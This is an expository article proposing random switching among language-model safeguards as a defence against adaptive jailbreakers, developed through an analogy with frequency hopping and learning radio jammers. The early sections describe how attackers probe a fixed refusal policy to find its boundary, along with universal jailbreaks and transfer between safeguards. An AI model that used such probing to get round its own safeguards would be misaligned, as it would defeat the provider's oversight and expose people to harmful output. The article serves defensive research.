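# Random switching among AI safeguards against learning jailbreakers, compared with frequency hopping

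## The comparison between radio jamming and jailbreaking

Random switching among safeguards is a proposed defence for AI language models against people who try to get forbidden help from them. The model's provider keeps several safeguards that work about equally well and picks at random which one applies at any moment. The idea comes from frequency hopping in radio, where a transmitter jumps at random among equally good channels and leaves a jammer with no pattern to learn. The hope is that switching safeguards would also leave an attacker with no pattern to learn.

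### Safeguards around a language model

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Prediction alone doesn't stop it from explaining how to build a weapon, so providers add safeguards. A safeguard is any component that makes the model refuse a request or that blocks its output.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, sorts safeguards by the point at which they act. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the model itself so that it refuses. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before the user's words. An input filter screens the request before it reaches the model, usually with a classifier (a separate model trained to tell harmful text from harmless) or handwritten rules. Some safeguards intervene while the model is writing. An output check examines the finished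 reply and can withhold it. The output check has more information than the input filter. In one example from *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), a classifier passed a request as safe at the input but flagged it correctly once it also had the reply.

A single filter can make a large difference. In the experiments of *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a model with no external filter answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from one standard test set and 178 of 200 from another. With an input filter in front of it, the same model answered 2 and 15. The filter also stopped 24 harmless requests, and the model turned down three more on its own. False refusals of this kind, where the system refuses a harmless request, are the usual price of a stricter safeguard. (The test sets are fixed lists, so nobody was rewording the requests that failed.)

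Large providers run several safeguards together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse, classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway, real-time blocking of unsafe output in some conversations, and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations.

Any such arrangement has a refusal policy, a written or learned rule for deciding which requests to refuse. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* have a policy that is both written and learned. Anthropic wrote rules in ordinary language for what its model, Claude, should help with (such as college chemistry homework) and what it should not (such as synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemicals), generated artificial examples from those rules, and trained classifiers on the examples. The first version cut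 the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But an attacker faces the policy the classifiers learned, which can differ from the written rules in ways nobody has checked.

### How an attacker learns a fixed policy

A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model gives content its safeguards should block. In Xu and colleagues' definition, an attacker takes a harmful request *P* that the model would refuse and applies some transformation *T* to get a new request *T*(*P*). The jailbreak succeeds if the reply to *T*(*P*) fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge compares the reply with *P*, not *T*(*P*), because the rewording may have hidden what the attacker wanted.

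Most attackers cannot see inside a commercial model, but they can send a request, read the reply, even if it is a refusal, and adjust the next request. An attempt is one request and its reply, and an adaptive attacker uses earlier attempts to choose the next request. Such an attacker may also practise on a different model first.

Against a fixed refusal policy, an attacker can keep building on what this kind of trial and error reveals. If one wording gets a refusal and a slightly different wording gets an answer, the attacker has located a small part of the boundary between what the system refuses and what it allows. That knowledge stays useful to the attacker, and to anyone the attacker tells, as long as the provider doesn't change the policy. The most damaging result is a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many different requests. Outsiders found a universal jailbreak when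 Anthropic paid them to try to break its first classifiers.

Safeguards that do well against a fixed collection of attacks have a poor record against attackers who can adapt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) treat this as settled enough to constrain how experiments are designed, and their own results support it. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attacker succeeds within the attempts allowed. An automated search given knowledge of the safeguard it faced succeeded on 0.74 of requests against a small undefended model, but on only 0.03 when a separate guard model checked the traffic. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, got past the same guard on 0.19 of requests with a thirtieth of the search budget. The success rate therefore depends on both the safeguard and the attacker, so a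 different attacker can make a figure like 0.03 obsolete even if the safeguard stays the same.

### Frequency hopping

A jammer is a transmitter that drowns out someone else's signal. It needs little power to jam one narrow channel, but the sender can escape by moving to another. Jamming the whole band prevents that escape but takes a great deal of power, as *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) explains. Frequency hopping exploits this difference in power. The sender divides the band into channels and time into short slots, then switches channels after each slot. A jammer that can cover only one channel and does not know the order of the channels hits the signal only occasionally.

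The receiver has to make the same jumps as the transmitter, so the two need a shared secret. Willem Broertjes's 1932 patent, *Method of maintaining secrecy in the transmission of wireless telegraphic messages*, describes messages moving among frequencies "known to the sender and receiver alone". Ten years later, the actress Hedy Lamarr and the composer George Antheil patented a version for radio-guided torpedoes that used a piano roll to switch among 88 frequencies. Military radios now carry a secret key, loaded in advance, that generates the hopping pattern at both ends. Paired Bluetooth devices also hop by a shared key, according to *Jamming Attacks and Anti-Jamming Strategies in Wireless Networks* (2021), and the exchange in which they agree on that key can itself be jammed.

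One way the secret can fail is that the order may only look random. Many radios generate it with a simple circuit that follows a fixed rule, and a jammer that works out the rule can predict the next channel and jam it. A truly random order is extremely hard to predict, but then the sender and receiver must both have a copy of it.

The other difficulty, described by Wiese and Papadimitratos (2015) in *Frequency hopping does not increase anti-jamming resilience of wireless channels*, is that the sender and receiver need shared randomness before they start transmitting but cannot use the jammed channel to share it. Their main theorem assumes that the receiver listens to every channel at once and that the jammer can divide its power as it likes. Without a shared secret, the sender can communicate reliably only if its power strictly exceeds the jammer's, the same condition as on a single fixed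 channel. A shared secret makes some positive rate of communication possible whatever the two powers are.

A provider that switches safeguards doesn't have to coordinate with a partner, as a frequency-hopping transmitter does with its receiver. The provider's own computers choose and apply each safeguard. Honest users don't need to know which one is in force, since a harmless request should pass all of them. An attacker has no key to steal because no sequence is shared, and has no rule to work out if the choices come from a sound random source.

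### A hiding game with two choices

Game theory makes precise the claim that a random hider leaves nothing to learn. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) begins with a zero-sum game, meaning one in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. In this game, called Pick-a-Hand, the Hider secretly puts either one coin in the left hand or two coins in the right. The Chooser then picks a hand and keeps whatever is in it.

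| Coins the Chooser wins | Hider puts one coin in the left hand | Hider puts two coins in the right hand |
|---|---|---|
| Chooser picks left | 1 | 0 |
| Chooser picks right | 0 | 2 |

A Hider who always makes the same choice loses every round once the Chooser notices. With the safest fixed choice, the left hand, the Hider loses one coin per round.

If the Hider chooses at random, using the left hand with probability *y* and the right with probability 1 − *y*, a Chooser who picks left wins *y* coins on average, and one who picks right wins 2(1 − *y*). The Hider wants to minimize the larger of these amounts. Raising *y* increases the first and lowers the second, so the Hider does best when *y* = 2(1 − *y*), which gives *y* = 2/3. The Hider then loses 2/3 of a coin per round on average, whichever hand the Chooser picks. Similarly, a Chooser who picks left with probability 2/3 wins at least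 2/3 of a coin per round on average, whatever the Hider does.

A rule like this, which chooses among actions with fixed probabilities, is called a mixed strategy. The value of the game is the amount that both players can guarantee, here 2/3. John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions has a value.

The Hider could announce the odds without helping the Chooser, and this is what matters for jamming. A Chooser who knows the odds, or has inferred them from a thousand rounds, still averages 2/3, because both hands give the same average return. Only the outcome of the current draw would be useful to know. The odds are uneven here because the Hider loses more when the Chooser finds the coins in the right hand. If each hand held one coin, the Hider would use them equally and the value of the game would be 1/2. With *n* equally good hiding places, it would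 be 1/*n*.

This last game describes hopping among *n* equal channels against a jammer that can cover one of them. The jammer hits one slot in *n* on average, and a jammer that learns which channel to choose from what it observes provably can do no better.

### The proposal

The provider holds a set of *n* safeguards that, used alone, each block about the same share of harmful requests and wrongly refuse about the same share of harmless ones. Switching means drawing one safeguard at random, with equal probability, and using only that one until the next draw. The attacker may know the whole set and the odds, but not which safeguard is in use. A few experimental language-model systems already do something similar with their prompts or their decoding settings (which govern how a model picks its next word).

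The provider can draw a safeguard at random for every request, so two attempts in a row may face different safeguards. It can also draw once per session, so an attacker faces one safeguard for a whole conversation, or once per period, such as a day, so every user faces the same safeguard until the period ends. In all three cases the model's own trained refusals stay the same, unless the provider pays to keep several differently trained models and switches among them.

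Stacking means running several safeguards on the same request, any of which can block it. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the usual reasoning that one detector may catch what another misses. Suppose two safeguards each miss one harmful request in ten. Switching between them still lets through one in ten, since only one examines any given request. Stacking them lets through one in a hundred if their misses are independent, and more if the same requests tend to defeat both. A stack also refuses every harmless request that any of its safeguards would refuse. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack had a false-refusal rate of 0.83, well above the 0.60 they had estimated from the layers individually.

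Replacing old safeguards with better ones, as providers also do, is different from switching too. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a system that considers both sides of an exchange together, and reduced the refusal rate on harmless requests to 0.05%. OpenAI reproduces the jailbreaks that people report, fixes them and tests again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the newer model refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) automates the process with a memory of safety rules that starts empty and grows as attacks arrive. In all these cases the provider hopes never to return to the earlier version, whereas a provider who switches returns to earlier safeguards regularly, because those in the set are equally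 good and the benefit is supposed to come from choosing among them at random.

A provider that varies its safeguards according to risk is not switching randomly among them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker who understands what triggers the stricter treatment can predict when it will apply, which a random draw would prevent.

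The radio result makes switching attractive because jailbreaking closely resembles jamming. The attacker corresponds to the jammer, the safeguards to the channels, and the request, session or period to the slot. A jailbreak built for one safeguard works when that safeguard is in use, just as noise on one channel works when the sender is using that channel. If each jailbreak beats only one of the *n* safeguards, a single attempt succeeds at most one time in *n*, and the attacker cannot improve those odds by studying past refusals. This guarantee would hold even against attackers nobody has tested, unlike a success rate measured against particular attacks. The provider also would not have to invent a better safeguard, only collect several of about equal quality and choose among them at random.

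## Uniform frequency hopping against a Q-learning jammer

Q-learning is a method for finding good actions by trial and error. It estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and adjusts the estimate slightly after every try. A jammer can use it without knowing anything about the radio in advance, as long as it gets some sign of whether it hit the signal.

### How the jammer learns

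The jammer keeps a table with one entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for every pair of a situation *s* and an action *a*. After each slot it changes the entry it has just tested:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [ *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

| Symbol | General meaning | Meaning for a jammer that covers one channel |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The situation before the action | The channel the radio used in the previous slot |
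| *a* | The action | The channel the jammer covers in this slot |
| *r* | The immediate reward | 1 for a hit, 0 for a miss |
| *s*′ | The situation after the action | The channel the radio used in this slot |
| max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) | The highest entry for the new situation, over all actions *a*′ | What the jammer expects to win from the next slot onwards |
| *γ* | The discount factor, at least 0 and below 1 | How much later hits count compared with a hit now |
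| *α* | The learning rate, between 0 and 1 | How far one result moves the entry |

The term in brackets is the error in the old entry, calculated as the action's value estimated from the latest slot minus the value in the table. The jammer would hardly learn if *α* were close to 0 and would discard its old estimate at each update if *α* were 1.

The jammer usually picks the channel with the highest entry in its Q-table for the current situation. It also has to try other channels occasionally, because it can't correct an estimate that is too low for a channel it never tries.

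Designers choose the reward, and Zhang, Wu and Hu (2025), in *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning*, give their jammer +1 for a hit and −1 for a miss. Using these rewards instead of 1 and 0 changes the numbers in the table but not which action is best. With rewards of 1 and 0 and *γ* set to 0, each entry is an estimate of how often the action hits.

### A radio with four channels

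Suppose the radio has four channels and repeats the order 1-3-2-4. The jammer's table has 16 entries, all of which start at 0. Let *α* be 1/2 and *γ* be 0. (Ignoring the future costs the jammer nothing here, because its choice has no effect on where the radio goes next.)

After channel 1 the radio always goes to channel 3. If the jammer tries channel 2 in that situation, it misses, and the entry stays at 0. When it tries channel 3 it hits, and the entry rises to 0 + 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 1/2. The next hit raises it to 1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 3/4, the one after that to 7/8, and so on towards 1. The same thing happens in the other three situations. A jammer that works through the channels one at a time until it finds the right one needs at most four visits to each situation, or 16 slots in all. From then on it can hit every slot. Its entries approach these values:

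| Radio's last channel | Jam channel 1 | Jam channel 2 | Jam channel 3 | Jam channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This radio uses each channel exactly a quarter of the time. A jammer that only counted how often each channel came up would find no pattern to exploit, and if it stayed on one channel it would hit one slot in four. But equal use of the channels isn't enough to protect the radio, because a jammer can use the order of the hops to predict the next channel.

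A longer pattern mostly delays the jammer. If channel 1 leads sometimes to 3 and sometimes to 2, a jammer that remembers one channel can't predict every hop, but a jammer that remembers two or three might. Remembering more channels makes the jammer's table much larger, though. With four channels, a jammer that remembers the last five it saw faces 4⁵ = 1,024 situations and has to fill in 4,096 entries. Deep Q-learning avoids this by replacing the table with a neural network that estimates the entries, so that experience in one situation carries over to similar ones. For Zhang and colleagues' jammer, the situation is a 200-by-200 picture of the power across the whole band over the last 200 milliseconds.

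Now suppose the radio draws each channel independently with probability 1/4, including the one it has just used. If the jammer tries channel 3 after the radio has used channel 1, it hits a quarter of the time. The same is true for every other combination of previous channel and jammed channel, so the average reward is 1/4 for all 16 entries.

The jammer's entries will fluctuate around that average. A hit followed by two misses takes an entry from 0 to 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. After a lucky run on channel 3, the jammer will favour that channel even though the hops have no pattern, and it will still hit one slot in four. If it gradually lowers *α* as evidence builds up, the fluctuations die away and the entries all settle at 1/4.

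This doesn't change when the jammer looks further ahead. With *γ* = 0.9, the entries against random hopping all settle at 0.25 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.5, so the jammer has no reason to prefer any channel. Against the repeating order, the right channel in each situation settles at 10 and the wrong ones at 9, because a wrong choice loses one hit.

### The general result and its proof

If a radio with *N* channels chooses one uniformly and independently in each slot, a jammer that covers *m* channels per slot has an expected hit rate of *m*/*N*. This holds whatever method the jammer uses, including Q-learning or a neural network, and even if it has a perfect record of every past slot.

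To prove this, take any one slot. Let *H* be everything the jammer knows when it has to choose: the radio's past channels, its own past hits and misses, and the radio's hopping odds. From *H*, perhaps with some dice rolls of its own, the jammer picks a set *J* of *m* channels. The radio's draw, *A*, is independent of *H* and of the jammer's dice, so it is independent of *J* as well. Each channel in *J* therefore has a chance of 1/*N* of being the one the radio uses. The radio can use only one channel at a time, so these chances add up:

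P(*A* is in *J*, given *H*) = 1/*N* + 1/*N* + … + 1/*N* (*m* terms) = *m*/*N*

The chance of a hit is *m*/*N* after every possible history *H*, so the jammer can expect *T* × *m*/*N* hits over *T* slots.

Because the chance of a hit is the same whatever happened in earlier slots, the hits also behave like independent tosses of a biased coin, and the jammer's hit rate soon settles near its expected value. If the jammer blocks one of 12 channels in each slot, the expected number of hits over 10,000 slots is 833, with a standard deviation of about 28.

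If the jammer picks its *m* channels uniformly at random, it covers the radio's channel with probability *m*/*N* whatever hopping rule the radio uses, so no rule can guarantee the radio a lower chance of being jammed. Each side can guarantee *m*/*N*, which is therefore the value of the game.

Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers*, prove a formula that also covers uneven hopping. Let *p*(*k*) be the probability that the radio uses channel *k*, and *h*(*k*) the probability that the jammer covers it. The chance of a hit is the sum of *p*(*k*) × *h*(*k*) over all channels. The values of *h*(*k*) add up to *m*, so when every *p*(*k*) equals 1/*N*, the chance of a hit is *m*/*N* however the jammer spreads its effort. If the radio uses one of its four channels 40% of the time and each of the others 20%, a jammer that has learned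 this can stay on the most-used channel and hit 40% of slots, even if the radio draws its channel independently each time.

### Four conditions

The radio result, read as a guarantee about how much the jammer can achieve, depends on four conditions:

1. The radio makes each draw independently and keeps it hidden until it uses it.
2. Jamming one channel does nothing on another.
3. The channels are equally good.
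4. Losses add up over slots, so that no single hit is decisive.

A repeating order fails on independence. A radio can also get into trouble by keeping a perfectly random draw for too long. Suppose it draws one of four channels at random but sends ten packets before it draws again, and suppose the jammer can move after every packet. The jammer tries one channel after another and stays put once it hits. It wastes 0, 1, 2 or 3 packets on the search, 1.5 on average, and then hits all the rest, for 8.5 hits in 10. The draw was hidden when the radio made it but not while the radio went on using it. A provider that draws a safeguard once per session or once per day gives an attacker the same kind of opening. (A jammer quick enough to find the signal and jam it within a single slot escapes the proof too, since its choice then depends on the current draw.)

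The proof also assumes that a jammer covering *m* channels spoils only those *m*. If noise on one of the four channels also ruins a neighbouring one, the jammer spoils two channels by targeting one, and its hit rate doubles to 1/2. If the noise spoils all four, hopping gives no protection. Safeguards have the same problem when a jailbreak made for one also works against another, which is called transfer. To the extent that jailbreaks transfer, a provider's ten safeguards are equivalent to fewer than ten separate channels.

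Equal quality matters because *m*/*N* is the share of slots jammed, and some hits do more damage than others. Suppose one of the four channels carries twice as much traffic as each of the others. A jammer that stays on that channel hits a quarter of the slots but destroys two fifths of the traffic. The radio should use the good channel less often than the others, for the same reason that the Hider in Pick-a-Hand used the two-coin hand only a third of the time.

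With a one-in-four chance of hitting in each slot, the jammer has a 1 − (3/4)¹⁰, or 94%, chance of hitting at least once in ten slots. A radio can tolerate such hits because it can resend the lost packet or add spare bits that let the receiver repair small errors. In a drone link simulated in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication* (Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk, 2026), a code able to correct one wrong bit cut the loss of 1,000-bit packets from 1.3% to 0.08%. But if one hit were enough for the jammer to succeed, hopping would only determine how long that took, which is *N*/*m* slots on average, or four in this example. An attacker who wants one set of dangerous instructions from a language model may well be in that position.

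### What a jammer can observe

The jammer in the four-channel example had an advantage over real jammers because it saw the radio's channel after every slot. Real jammers have to rely on energy on a channel and overheard acknowledgements.

Energy is the easier to get. The jammer in Bout, Brighente and colleagues (2022), in *FOLPETTI*, uses the strength of the signal it receives on the channel it is attacking, so it never has to stop and listen. The one in Aissou, Chou and Kim (2026), in *Co-Evolving Zero-Day Jamming*, also senses only the channel it is jamming. It looks for a statistical regularity in the radio's signal that noise doesn't share, and when that regularity fades it infers that the radio has noticed the attack and hopped away. (The model assumes that the jammer can cancel out its own transmission perfectly while it listens, which is optimistic.)

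A jammer can tell from energy where the radio is, but not whether the jamming worked. To find that out, it can listen to the receiver, which in many systems sends a short acknowledgement (ACK) when a packet arrives intact and a negative acknowledgement (NACK) when it doesn't. Zhang and colleagues base their jammer's reward entirely on these messages. The messages are imperfect evidence of successful jamming. A packet can also fail because the channel is bad, as Aissou and colleagues point out, and a radio could send false signals to mislead the jammer.

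None of this evidence weakens the *m*/*N* result. The proof already assumes that the jammer has a complete record of the past, and a jammer that infers part of that record from signal strengths and acknowledgements has less information.

A jammer can learn other useful things, however. In *Jamming Bandits*, Amuru, Tekin and colleagues (2014) studied how well a jammer could learn to jam using only overheard ACKs and NACKs. They modelled this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds and has to split the plays between testing machines and using the best one so far. Each machine is a combination of the type of jamming signal, its average power, and the fraction of the time it is on. A jammer that transmits a quarter of the time can use four times the power while it is on for the same average, and such pulses often do more damage than a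 steady signal. The reward is the error rate the jammer causes, above some target, divided by the power it uses.

Amuru and colleagues prove that their jammer learns the best settings against a radio with fixed settings. They measure its learning by regret, the gap between the reward the jammer has collected and what it would have collected with the best settings from the start. Regret grows more slowly than the number of slots, so the average regret per slot shrinks towards zero.

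This jammer learns how to hit effectively with little power, but it does not learn which channel the radio will use next. Uniform hopping limits how often the jammer hits, but not how much damage each hit does. The power savings could also matter indirectly, because a jammer that needs half as much power per channel can cover twice as many channels, which doubles *m*.

This kind of learning can be slow in practice. The original algorithm tests every combination of settings separately, and Thornton and Buehrer (2022) found in *Linear Jamming Bandits* that with a fine enough grid of settings, it was still exploring after 10,000 packets. Their method uses a jammer's results from one combination to predict the results of others. It converged about ten times faster but, unlike the original, isn't guaranteed to reach the best settings eventually.

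Q-learning can pick up the same sort of knowledge. In *Game-Based Intelligent Jamming Strategy without Prior Information in Wireless Communications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a Q-learning jammer faces a radio that both hops and changes its power. The jammer performs within 0.5% of what it could achieve with prior information about the radio. But the model assumes that the jammer finds the current channel by sensing, which takes much less time than the radio spends there. The jammer uses Q-learning to choose how much power to use and for what share of the time.

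### Learning jammers in simulations

Chen and Zhou ran the experiment closest to the theorem. Their simulated radio had 12 channels and their jammer covered one, so the uniform rate is 1/12, or 8.3%. Each run lasted 10,000 slots, and they averaged over 20 runs. They tried four jammers: one that chose at random, one that swept through the channels, a bandit learner modelled on the jammer of Bout and colleagues, and a "white-box" jammer, a term that in security means an attacker who knows how the defence works. On the other side were eight rules for choosing channels, all of which learned as they went. Four of them show the range:

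| Radio's rule | Hit by random jammer | Hit by sweeping jammer | Hit by bandit jammer | Hit by white-box jammer | Data rate against white-box jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUFH-EXP3++ | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 2.4 Mbps |
| EXP3 | 8.3% | 8.5% | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.3 Mbps |
| LC-Tsallis-INF | 8.4% | 8.5% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 3.2 Mbps |
| D-PACT-Safe95 | 8.3% | 4.8% | 7.9% | 10.8% | 3.1 Mbps |

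The random jammer hit one slot in twelve against every rule, as expected, because a uniformly random jammer can guarantee that rate whatever the radio does. The white-box jammer did twice as well against LC-Tsallis-INF, a rule that learns which channels are good and favours them, because the jammer could learn those preferences.

Favoring some channels was not clearly a mistake. LC-Tsallis-INF took nearly twice as many hits from the white-box jammer as AUFH-EXP3++ but still delivered a third more data, because the channels in this simulation differed greatly in quality. D-PACT-Safe95, Chen and Zhou's own design, caps the expected hit rate at 11% and otherwise favors good channels. Against the sweeping jammer, its hit rate fell below the uniform-hopping baseline of 8.3% because it receives a forecast of where the jammer is likely to strike, and a sweep is easy to forecast. The baseline is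 calculated rather than measured because none of the eight rules tested was purely uniform.

Grekhov and colleagues' jammer resembles the one in the four-channel example. It counts how often the radio has moved from each of 16 channels to each of the others, then jams the channel that has most often followed the current one. The radio uses deep Q-learning, with a penalty for every hit and a small bonus for spreading its use over the channels. At slot 200 of 1,500, the jammer's hit rate was 12.5%, twice the uniform rate of 6.25%. By the end it was between 2.7% and 3.7%, depending on the jammer's power.

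That is better than the theorem allows against a good jammer, but this jammer follows a fixed rule, so a radio that learns the rule can avoid the jammer. Grekhov and colleagues describe what the radio learned as uniform random hopping because it used the 16 channels almost equally (its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spread its choices, was above 99.7% of the maximum). I would read that evidence more cautiously for any learner, since a radio with four channels that kept repeating the order 1-3-2-4 would score 100% without hopping randomly.

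By the end of training, the radio took the highest-rated channel on about 95% of hops and chose at random the rest of the time. A jammer with a copy of the network could predict most of the radio's hops.

A learning radio's performance also depends on how fast the jammer learns. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the radio had ten channels, and a deep Q-learning jammer covered three neighbouring ones while a simpler jammer swept the band. The learning radio achieved about 95% of its maximum throughput when the deep Q-learning jammer kept to a fixed policy, but only 70% when that jammer updated its policy as often as the radio did. Zhang and colleagues also tested conventional hopping, which follows a preset pattern of finite length. The learning jammer had trouble countering it, perhaps because the jammer's 200 milliseconds of history covered only the last 20 hops. But conventional hopping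 delivered less traffic than the learning radio. It ignores what the jammer does, so it can't exploit a predictable jammer. Against jammers that followed a fixed pattern, it got about 65% of its traffic through, while a deep Q-learning radio reached 97%.

The results of Bout and colleagues seem to contradict the theorem. They simulated a Wi-Fi access point that had 12 channels, chose among them at random, and sent a packet every tenth of a second. Their jammer, FOLPETTI, covered one channel at a time. It tallied its successes and failures on each channel and used the tallies to choose its next channel, with enough randomness to keep exploring. Over 1,000 simulations, FOLPETTI hit 15.5% of packets, nearly twice the 8.3% that the theorem gives for one channel in twelve. A deep-learning jammer hit 12.5%.

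The access point stayed on its channel until more than a fifth of its packets were failing, rather than drawing a new channel for each packet. This gave FOLPETTI time to find the current channel without having to predict the next one. In one run, the access point settled on channel 8 shortly after second 49, and FOLPETTI was jamming it by second 54, some 50 packets later. The same detection rule explains why even a jammer given every hop in advance managed only 17.5%, because the access point moved whenever the jammer did much more damage than that.

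## Hopping when switching is costly or channels differ in quality

Hopping uniformly in every slot gives a radio the lowest hit rate it can guarantee, but the radio also has to deliver data. Changing channels takes time, and if the radio saves time by staying on each channel for several slots, a jammer has a chance to find it. Some channels also carry more data than others, but a jammer can learn which ones they are if the radio uses them more often. A provider that switches safeguards faces both problems.

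### How long to stay on a channel

A radio can't transmit while its hardware settles on a new frequency. *Joint Adaptation of Frequency Hopping and Transmission Rate for Anti-jamming Wireless Systems* (Hanawal, Abdel-Rahman and Krunz, 2016) gives a settling time of about 7.6 milliseconds for one wireless chipset. The link loses more time whenever the sender and receiver don't hop at exactly the same moment.

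*Anti-Jamming Games in Multi-Band Wireless Ad Hoc Networks* (Im and Lee, 2021) includes this cost in a game between a radio and a jammer. In each time slot, the jammer scans *m* of the band's *M* channels and jams the radio if it is using one of them. The radio earns *R* for each slot in which its transmission gets through and loses *L* for each slot in which it is jammed. Each hop subtracts *C* from the radio's payoff and takes it to a random channel, with all *M* equally likely. In one example, *M* is 60, *m* is 5, *R* and *C* are both 5, and *L* is 20. Being jammed therefore reduces the radio's payoff by 25 (the missed reward plus the loss), five times as much as a hop does.

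Im and Lee analyse the game as an arms race in which the two sides take turns finding the best reply to each other's strategy. The jammer starts by scanning five of the 60 channels at random in each slot. The radio's risk of being jammed is 5/60, or 8.3%, whether it hops or stays. Because each hop carries a penalty, the radio's best reply is to stay until the jammer hits it and then hop.

But if a radio stays on one channel, a jammer can find it by elimination. The jammer's best reply is to sweep the band, scanning five new channels in each slot until it has covered all 60 in 12 slots. After *K* safe slots on one channel, the jammer has ruled out *Km* channels, and the radio must be on one of the other *M* − *Km*. The chance of a hit in the next slot is therefore *m*/(*M* − *Km*), which rises with each safe slot.

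| Safe slots so far on this channel | Chance of a hit in the next slot if the radio stays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 14.3% |
| 6 | 16.7% |
| 9 | 33.3% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 11 | 100% |

A hop takes the risk back to *m*/*M*, or 8.3%, because the new channel could be anywhere in the jammer's sweep.

Against a sweeping jammer, the radio does best to stay on a channel for up to some maximum number of slots and then hop, even if the jammer hasn't found it. Im and Lee prove that a single threshold is enough. Staying becomes less valuable with each safe slot because the risk of being jammed rises, while the value of hopping doesn't change, because the radio's past no longer matters after a hop. So once hopping becomes the better choice, it remains better.

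In the example, the radio should stay for at most six slots. If each slot's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, Im and Lee's equations give a break-even risk of about 16%, so the radio should accept the 14.3% risk of a sixth slot but not the 16.7% risk of a seventh.

The jammer can respond once more. Since the radio never stays on a channel longer than six slots, the jammer only has to avoid the channels it scanned in the last five slots. This does exactly as much damage as the full sweep, so neither side can gain by changing strategy again.

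The table shows the race as simple averages per slot, calculated from Im and Lee's probabilities without discounting later rewards.

| Jammer | Radio | Slots hit | Hops per 100 slots | Radio's average reward per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scans at random | Stays until hit | 8.3% | 8 | 2.50 |
| Sweeps | Stays until hit | 15.4% | 15 | 0.38 |
| Sweeps | Stays at most six slots | 10.5% | 21 | 1.32 |
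| Avoids channels scanned in the last five slots | Stays at most six slots | 10.5% | 21 | 1.32 |
| Any of these | Hops in every slot | 8.3% | 100 | −2.08 |

Hopping in every slot does worst, even though no other rule in the table has a lower hit rate. Each hop subtracts 5 from the radio's score, which is as much as a successful slot adds.

The threshold rises with the hopping cost and the number of channels, and falls with the cost of a hit and the number of channels the jammer scans at once. On the simple averages, only the ratio of the hopping cost to the full cost of a hit matters. If hopping is free, the radio should hop in every slot, as in the uniform case. It should stay for up to three slots if a hop costs 4% as much as a hit, and for up to nine if it costs 80%.

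Hanawal and colleagues find the same kind of threshold in a game where the radio can also change its transmission rate. Slower signals are harder to jam. The radio transmits at a high rate when it first moves to a new channel, slows down as the risk of discovery grows, and then hops. Compared with hopping alone, this raised average throughput about 15-fold with only three channels to hide among, and about 1.4-fold with six.

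### Why the jammer has to randomize too

A jammer that always sweeps in the same order is also predictable. The radio could eventually learn the order, move to a channel the jammer has just scanned, and leave eleven slots later, just before the jammer returns. In the 60-channel example, a radio that chose channels this way would never be jammed, and its average reward would rise from 1.32 to 4.55 per slot.

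Im and Lee's jammer can prevent this by drawing a new random sweep order each time it finds the radio. Against a single radio, this does as much damage as a fixed sweep would do to a radio that hadn't learned the order. If several radios share the band, it does less damage, because the jammer abandons its search for the others whenever it finds one. In their simulations with up to six radios, the jammer did as well as a full sweep by choosing at random among the channels it hadn't scanned in the last six slots. But to know how many slots to remember, the jammer has to know the radios' threshold, which depends on costs it may not be able to observe.

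Even a jammer that makes some random choices can have habits a radio can exploit. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, simulate one that has two channels to choose from. After jamming a transmission it stays where it is 80% of the time, and after finding nothing it moves 80% of the time. If this jammer detects every transmission on its channel, a radio that changes channel after every slot will meet it only 20% of the time. A radio that chose at random would meet it half the time. (Alternating between two channels would of course be disastrous against a jammer that learned to expect it.)

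### When the opponent sees every move

In Im and Lee's game, the radio benefits from staying on its channel because the jammer has to scan the right channel to find it. If the jammer could detect the radio's channel after every slot, it could attack that same channel in the next slot.

Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2021), in *Repeated Games with Switching Costs*, study zero-sum games in which one player incurs a switching cost when it changes actions and the other sees each action afterwards. They prove that the first player needs to remember only its previous action. The best probabilities for its next action can depend on the previous one, so the draws may no longer be independent. They also prove that the best strategy usually stays the same when the switching cost changes slightly.

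Suppose all channels are equally good, the jammer can cover one of them, and the radio loses 1 unit when it is hit and *c* units when it hops. If the radio stays on its channel more often than it would under a uniform random draw, the jammer's best reply is to attack the previous channel. Each percentage point added to the chance of staying then saves 0.01*c* in hopping losses but adds 0.01 in losses from hits. Uniform hopping is therefore still the best strategy when *c* is below 1, while the radio does better never to move when *c* is above 1.

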